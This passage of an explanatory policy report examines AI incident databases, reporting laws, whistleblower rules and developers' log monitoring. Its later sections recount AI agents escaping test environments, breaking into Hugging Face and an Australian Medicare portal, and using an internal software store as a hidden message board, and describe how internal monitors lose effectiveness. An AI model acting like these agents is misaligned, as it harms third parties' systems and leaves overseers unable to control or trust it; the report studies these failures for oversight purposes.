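Sexualised images of children and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and compulsive use of a system for only 79. In 779 incidents the main failure was in how people designed, deployed or governed the system, compared with 196 in which the model itself malfunctioned. The researchers treat that comparison as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately about which failure had occurred.

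Jiao and colleagues warn against reading the ranking as a measure of which harms are most common. A faked nude picture has a date, a victim and often a police report, while a child's dependence on a chatbot grows in private over months and may never lead to a reportable event. None of the 1,331 incidents went into the researchers' category for desensitisation, in which children become used to disturbing material. Incident databases would probably show no cases whether desensitisation was rare or widespread.

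They also note that no account comes from a child. All of them come from journalists, litigants, regulators or companies. They did not record countries, so nobody can tell from their data how far the mainly English-language sources skew the picture.

### What the databases are good for

A single well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, even if many similar cases went unrecorded. A company that plans to use a chatbot for customer service can look up what went wrong for others. For this purpose, the entries must be accurate, but the database doesn't have to include most incidents.

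Cases also show where a safeguard would have to act. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn photographs of their classmates into fake nude images. The girls pictured had never used the app, so protections for users could not have helped them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the safeguard has to act when someone tries to generate such an image, by restricting pictures of real people who have not consented.

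McGregor credits the AI Incident Database with helping lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents. But he writes that companies and governments have not shared incident data as he had hoped. He thinks companies hold back because a frank written account of a failure could be used as evidence against them in a lawsuit.

The databases can also provide a minimum count. If an analyst finds three confirmed cases after removing duplicates, at least three happened. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that counts some events twice usually gives a reasonable minimum, because so many harms go unreported. That is probably true of harm as a whole, but for a rare and newsworthy event, duplicates could outnumber unreported cases.

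### Why the counts are not rates

The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that become entries

The number of entries in an incident database could double because people use AI twice as much, because each use has become twice as dangerous, or because journalists are twice as interested, and the count alone is not enough to determine which. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of use and a clear account of what the database misses.

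Entries in the AI Incident Database that matched a search for chatbot and self-harm cases rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated the underlying numbers for the United States, using OpenAI's published figures and assuming that other chatbots behaved similarly. Conversations in which someone sought support over suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those with a poor reply rose by only about two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

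Extrapolating from one company's products to all chatbots is a weak point. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. Still, anyone who looked only at the database would have seen a sixfold rise, with no way to know that the risk per conversation might be falling.

Trout and colleagues, in their work on insuring AI agents, made a similar comparison for generative AI as a whole. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while companies' spending on access to the underlying models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91.3%. A broader index, which added lawsuits, company disclosures and measures of consumer use, fell by just over 80%.

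Trout and colleagues identify two opposing biases. Public attention to AI increases reporting, which makes the technology look more dangerous as it spreads. But as AI becomes routine, journalists may stop covering ordinary failures, so a larger share goes unreported. The researchers suspect that the second effect is much larger. If so, some of the apparent improvement is due to reduced coverage.

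For harm per dollar to have stayed the same, the share of harms that reached the database would have had to fall to about an eleventh of its 2023 level. That seems like a large drop for two years, so some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody measured coverage in either year. The comparison also sets business spending against incidents that mostly involved consumers, which is one reason to give the broader index more weight.

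Each topic's share of media coverage has the same weakness. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks which themes are gaining or losing attention relative to the others. If stories about deepfakes triple, privacy's share of coverage can fall even while privacy incidents increase.

### How drug regulators use raw reports

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that do not give rates. They often don't know how many patients took a drug, and they know that doctors report only a small share of reactions. So they compare the mix of reactions across drugs, using the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR), a method that Evans, Waller and Davis described in 2001. Here is an example with invented numbers:

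| Reports about | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about Drug X and 1% of the reports about all other drugs:

PRR = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Evans and colleagues suggested investigating further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the numbers differ from what chance would produce, is at least 4. The statistic is about 39 for these figures, so Drug X qualifies. This result is a *signal*, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not show that the drug causes liver injury, or that patients who take it face three times the risk.

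The method works because the total number of reports about a drug partly corrects for how many people take it and how readily doctors report its effects. If doctors had reported half as many reactions of every kind to Drug X, there would be 15 liver injuries in 500 reports, and the ratio would still be 3. The correction fails when reporting changes for just one reaction to one drug. If a newspaper story about Drug X and liver damage doubled only the liver reports, there would be 60 in 1,030, and the ratio would rise to 5.8 even though the drug had not changed.

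After a widely reported suicide, journalists look for more cases involving the same chatbot, and their stories go into the databases. Duplicate entries raise the count further. The OECD data had 77 entries for three cases, which would have produced a very strong signal if an analyst had not cleaned the data.

AI databases also lack the thousands of routine reports that make it possible to compare drugs. Drug regulators receive reports of headaches and rashes, which show the ordinary mix of reactions. Editors of AI databases deliberately leave out routine errors, and 1,460 incidents spread over every kind of AI system leave most products with a handful of entries or none. A chatbot will always have a higher share of self-harm cases than "all other AI systems" if that group includes self-driving cars. The chatbot would have to be compared with other chatbots, which leaves even fewer incidents.

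Deciding what to count is also harder for AI than for drugs. A drug has a fixed composition, and regulators code reactions using a standard medical dictionary. An AI product can change substantially while keeping its name, and Atherton and McGregor caution against assuming that a system named in 2022 is the same one in 2026. Sometimes nobody knows which model was involved. Databases use different categories of harm, and these can be unreliable even within one database, as the AIAAIC labels show.

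A drug regulator that sees signs that a drug may be harmful can ask the manufacturer for data or call for a proper study. If the editors of an AI incident database noticed a cluster of similar failures in one chatbot, they could publish it and write to the developer, but they could not make the developer hand over its logs.

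## Reports by companies and their staff

A law, unlike the editors of a public database, can make a developer report what is in its logs. Such a law can reach harms that no victim noticed, because the duty falls on the company that holds the evidence. A compulsory report does some good only if five things happen:

1. The company becomes aware of the event.
2. Staff judge whether the event lies above the *reporting threshold*, meaning the severity or type of event that makes a report compulsory.
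3. The company files before the deadline.
4. The report contains enough for an outsider to understand what happened.
5. The authority reads it and acts.

The reporting deadline normally runs from when the company becomes aware of a failure, so a company that never looks for failures misses no deadlines. Staff decide in private whether an event meets the reporting threshold. If they decide it doesn't, the authority usually never learns of the decision, and nobody outside the company can check it.

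### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. Article 73 applies to developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both duties concern a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

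- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In California, a law known as SB 53 requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

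- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

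SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way as SB 53 but set a shorter deadline for reporting one.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 |
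|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of the largest models | Large developers of such models |
| What counts | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Essentially as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under a voluntary code | 2–15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours |
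| Near misses | No | No | Only some cases of deception by a model | As in California |
| Internal testing | Yes, if serious harm results | No, only systems in use | Yes, if the harm is severe enough | As in California |
| What is published | No duty to publish the report | No duty to publish the report | Safety frameworks; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Safety frameworks |
| Applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 |

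The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets the exact deadlines for Article 55. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of harm. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report has to include an analysis of the causes and mention related patterns, which can include data on near misses.

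Of these laws, only Article 73 is likely to reach the hidden discrimination that complaints miss. A hiring program that marks down older applicants could breach rules that protect a fundamental right, whereas SB 53 does not cover such discrimination at any scale. But Article 73 will have little effect until the obligations on high-risk systems apply. The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the obligations on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and policing, and 2 August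 2028 for safety components in products.

### Did the 2026 break-ins have to be reported?

In 2026 several companies' AI agents broke into other people's computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said this fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

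The provisions on stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold. Only the provision on deception could have applied, and for that the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, that the test was not designed to elicit deception, and that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

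EU law is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta think it arguably had no duty to, since the breach did not lead to death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) does not mention them.

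But a lawyer could reasonably argue that the breach fell under the third item in the definition, because the agents reached some private data at Hugging Face and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The strength of that argument would depend on whose data it was and whether anyone had breached an obligation to protect it.

The agents' takeover of the German programming wiki DseWiki raises the same question in a milder form. OpenAI filed a report on that too, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit a dormant wiki full of agents' messages into any of the four categories. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which article the company filed under. Hennis attributes the decision to file partly to the code OpenAI has signed, under which a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. He also notes that OpenAI had just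 promised to disclose more, and that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the risk of a fine, since the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and filing costs much less than that.

The AI Office judged the Hugging Face report insufficient, Fischer and Presta write, and the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

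So far, the public has learned little about the break-ins from compulsory reporting. GovAI notes that news of the recent incidents came from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They conclude that no break-in has clearly met the threshold in the US state laws.

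### The Medicare portal

A break-in at an Australian government website shows where delays occur when no law requires a report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of the break-in, drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave parliament.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that, without an account or password, it could use the public page to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of the portal's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created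 a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips. Agency staff found the email the next afternoon in their daily inbox check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. Staff in the responsible minister's office had meanwhile begun to worry that OpenAI would announce it first.

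On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

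OpenAI took 54 days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A legal deadline would have shortened only the 29-day delay. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, the EU code's five-day rule by 17 August, and a 15-day rule by 27 August. No such rule applied. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they could currently choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a law. Copying the American state laws would not have helped, because this breach, like the one at Hugging Face, hurt nobody.

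The government commissioned a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, though it has not published the review itself. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the most relevant ones:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, of events that include misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by agents.
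- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who disclose them. The model is an existing Australian rule that limits what the government may do with information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, including a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

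A threshold based on misaligned behaviour would have covered the Medicare breach. But the recommendations are only for the government to "consider" and "explore", and the details will depend on a bill planned for 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that don't notify it quickly. Police opened no criminal investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

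OpenAI has since promised to disclose more than any of these laws require. Its new policy covers every stage from development to public use and includes incidents that harmed no one, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. In one of the first six cases, models training in supposedly separate environments used an internal software store as a message board.

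The six cases published on 16 September did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for five weeks. The policy allows more time for cases that involve third parties, and it may be sensible to let the victim fix a flaw before announcing it. But this exception also covers the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about, and the company decides when it applies.

### A threshold that asks only whether there was a crash

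The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has used a much lower threshold since 2021. It ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, which drive without a human, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash or whether the crash reveals a danger to the public. NHTSA judges both, and it can compare reports from all the companies.

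Since June 2025, the order has given companies five days, up from one, to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Operators of driverless vehicles must also report lesser crashes every month if the property damage exceeds $1,000. The 2025 version no longer requires reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA publishes the data.

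In June 2022, NHTSA released about the first ten months of driver-assistance data collected under the order, covering 392 crashes, 273 of them in Teslas. The agency warned against using these figures to rank carmakers. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer tells them. A carmaker that collects less data therefore knows of fewer crashes to report, and a low reporting threshold can't correct for that.

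Companies have also failed to report fully or on time. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, the part that showed a fault in its software. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for sending in some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

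NHTSA could discover both failures because the crashes left other traces. A collision damages a car and often leads to a police report or an insurance claim. When an agent reads files on a badly monitored server, the developer's logs may be the only record. A low threshold is therefore harder to enforce for AI agents than for cars, but it is no harder to write. "An agent entered a computer system without its owner's permission" is about as easy to judge as "the airbag went off", and the Hugging Face and Medicare cases would both have met that threshold.

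### Confidential reports from individuals

A company's report depends on what its staff are willing to tell their managers. Aviation has a separate channel for reports from individuals, which grew out of a failure to share information about a near miss. In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

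The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The next year the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Its analysts remove details that could identify the sender, send out alerts about urgent hazards and put the anonymous account in a public database. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

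The FAA protects people who report to NASA in two ways. Its regulations forbid it to use a report as evidence against the person who made it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation it discovers some other way, if the person can show that they reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, must not have involved an accident or a crime, and must not show that the person was unfit for the job. The person must also have had no proven violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

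These limits mean that a pilot can't use the scheme to escape the consequences of a crash. The scheme mostly collects reports of near misses, which SB 53 and Article 3(49) leave out. Like the entries in incident databases, these reports don't show how often the events happen.

Some parts of this system would be easier for an AI laboratory to copy than others. An independent body with technical staff and no power to impose fines could take NASA's role. The immunity is harder to transfer. Pilots who report their own mistakes usually worry about their licences, and the FAA can relieve that worry. Engineers at AI companies have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear that their employer will sack them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A regulator's promise not to punish them would prevent neither.

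### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws address employees' fear of retaliation. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and brief their directors every quarter.

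The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who comes across evidence of a break-in. California's general whistleblower law protects more people, but only when they report broken laws. If the break-ins broke no law, as Fischer and Presta suggest was mostly the case, neither statute would help much. The US computer crime statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted by itself.

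The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a wider group, covering contractors, job applicants, trainees and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower may go straight to the authorities without telling the company first. If the person is then dismissed or otherwise disadvantaged at work, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive protects public disclosure only in some circumstances, such as when the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

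Protection under the EU rules is also limited to reports that someone has breached the AI Act. An employee who wanted to tell the AI Office about the Medicare breach would first have to work out whether it was a serious incident that the company had wrongly failed to report, and lawyers disagree about that even for Hugging Face. The directive does protect people who turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported.

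### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also disclose their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under rules that were not designed with AI in mind. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies can face liability for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this requirement brings AI harms into the open.

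The researchers took 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAC and the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates, and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had developed or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of about 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand and whether its next filing mentioned it.

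| Company's filings on this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Mentioned only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Mentioned only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never mentioned | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. The researchers compare two November 2024 incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's filings had warned of the type of risk involved when Google's chatbot told a student to die, but no filing mentioned the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

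Even the 44.5% overstates what a reader could learn, because it counts warnings about a type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a change in the text that referred to the incident. The result doesn't depend much on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they counted a mention of any AI harm, 26% of incidents still had no match.

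The study has the same gaps as its three databases, so it misses harms that never reached the news. Those are probably the harms least likely to worry an investor, which suggests that the true share of harms without a warning is more than half. A developer that isn't registered with the SEC doesn't file reports with it.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that filings record risks to companies but leave out risks to other people. They discuss requiring companies to disclose serious effects on others as well. They also discuss having public authorities hold companies to account for such harms, which would make the harms expensive and therefore material. They cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, which is some evidence that publication can change behaviour.

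### Proposals for better rules, and the objections

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, most of which fix a weakness at a particular step between an event and the authority's response. Two would lower the threshold for reporting by including near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Two would improve evidence by requiring developers to preserve specified data and by making it easier to trace an agent to its developer, so that a victim who finds an intruding agent can tell whose it is. GovAI also proposes a trial of *safe harbours*, which shield a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. The remaining two are independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and a duty on developers to plan fixes, with follow-up by the authorities and lessons shared across the industry.

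Over-reporting is the most practical objection. OpenAI had to search billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. If one run in a million contained some unauthorised step, two billion runs would produce 2,000 near misses, most of them trivial. US law creates a similar risk in banking, because it punishes banks for failing to report suspicious transactions but hardly ever for reporting too many. In 2023, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models this situation and shows that very high fines can make reports less useful, because banks protect themselves by reporting almost everything and the authorities can't tell which reports matter.

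Regulators can limit the problem without going back to a threshold of 50 deaths. NHTSA has companies report serious crashes within days and minor ones in a monthly batch. The EU code lets companies group similar incidents in one report. A rule for AI agents could require a prompt report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system, and a quarterly count of attempts that the company's own controls stopped. The count would also give researchers a denominator, which they lack for almost every AI harm.

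Legal exposure, which McGregor blamed for companies' reluctance to share incident data, is a more difficult objection. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant can still rely on the facts in it. A safe harbour could prevent that, but if it is too generous, a company could avoid its victims' claims by reporting an incident. The aviation scheme suggests a compromise. Its protection covers the report itself and minor, unintentional violations, but not accidents or crimes. Under a similar rule for AI, victims could still sue but would have to prove their case from other evidence, which is mostly in the developer's logs. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data therefore matters more if lawmakers also adopt its safe harbour.

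Companies also worry that reports will leak trade secrets or show attackers how to repeat a break-in. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. Until each summary appears, other developers learn little. Because only a handful of companies train the largest models, the summary must either be vague or reveal who filed a report. NHTSA publishes data on individual crashes but lets companies mark parts of a report as confidential, and Tesla has used this to withhold the written descriptions of its crashes. Readers can see when and roughly where a Tesla crashed, but not the company's account of what the car did.

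## Developers' monitoring of their own models

AI developers often learn of their models' failures from their own logs. Their servers normally keep a copy of chatbot conversations. When an AI agent works on a task, the log also holds the commands it ran, the results, and often its *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. These records exist whether or not anyone felt harmed, so by searching them, developers can find misbehaviour that no user would complain about.

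### From a log to a decision

Nobody could read all this text, so the search starts with software. This may be a *classifier*, which is a small model that recognises one kind of content, or a *monitor*, which is a more general model instructed to look for suspicious behaviour. Some monitors work live and can block an action before it happens. Others review transcripts offline, after the session ends. People then read some of what the software flags and decide whether to stop the system, fix the fault, retrain the model or warn anyone it harmed. Sometimes the company also tells the public.

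Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit, used public documents to work out how AI companies monitor their internal coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and the review arrives about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, several layers of software filter the material, and people read roughly 30 summaries a week. At both companies, the warning can arrive after someone has already accepted the agent's code.

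The researchers also describe how monitoring can weaken without anyone intending it. When a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps using rules based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. Staff drop rules that have never flagged a real problem, although a rule against a very rare event will usually have that record. Agents also submit a written explanation with their code, and reviewers tend to accept it. The analysis covers how the companies say their systems should run, so actual practice may be better or worse.

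### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000. A detector catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

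Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are real, so a reviewer who read 30 random flags a week would find a real case about once a month. The detector makes few mistakes per conversation, but most flags are false because ordinary conversations outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to one. For half the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 ordinary conversations.

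Developers can improve these odds by running a second check on whatever the detector flags. If a slower, more careful model rereads the 10,089 conversations with the same error rates, it passes on 81 real cases and 100 false ones, so 45% of the cases that reach a human reviewer are real. Together, the two checks miss 19 of the 100 dangerous conversations. This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because the same text may well mislead both.

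Reviewers could instead read conversations at random. If a behaviour occurs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.95, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a developer would need to read about 30,000 random conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At two minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours and turns up three cases on average. In general, the number of conversations needed is about three divided by the harm's rate. By the same formula, a company that reads 30,000 random conversations and finds nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to about 10,000 cases daily.

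Reading a random sample of model outputs is slow, but it can reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, whereas a detector mostly finds what its designers described.

### Harms in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper co-written by Anthropic employees, used this kind of automated search to look for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The search targeted conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgment with the chatbot's, or hand the user's personal decisions to it. A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Distortion of beliefs was rated severe if, for example, the chatbot had confirmed a delusion.

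| Finding | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Severe potential to distort moral judgment or personal decisions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each of the first two still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

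Some users came to believe that police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and acted on that belief by ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most of those who adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. They had not recognized the harm, or "named" it in Felstiner and colleagues' terms, so they saw nothing to complain about.

Other users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had written. In the chat, they said what the harm was, and some blamed the chatbot for it. A complaints office would never hear of it, and neither would Anthropic unless someone searched the logs.

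Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential attracted more thumbs-up than average. Their share of rated conversations also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. It sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

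The study is good evidence that such harms exist, but the exact rates are less certain. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 4,000 as severe, a third of the 0.076% would be false positives. Other errors would make the rates too low. The small model discarded about a tenth of the conversations that mattered, and a user who regretted something a month later would probably not return to the same chat to mention it. The researchers therefore treat their figures for actual harm as a minimum, which is reasonable if false positives are few.

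### Weeks of signals before the Hugging Face breach

Finding a problem in the logs achieves little if nobody acts on it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not meant to have internet access. Many looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks, and they inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI set out what happened in a technical report that August:

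| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal software store, which becomes a message board |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff trace this to the hacking test and let it continue |
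| 5 July | The software store has crashed, and staff find that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security breach |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents attacking the company's own systems |
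| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

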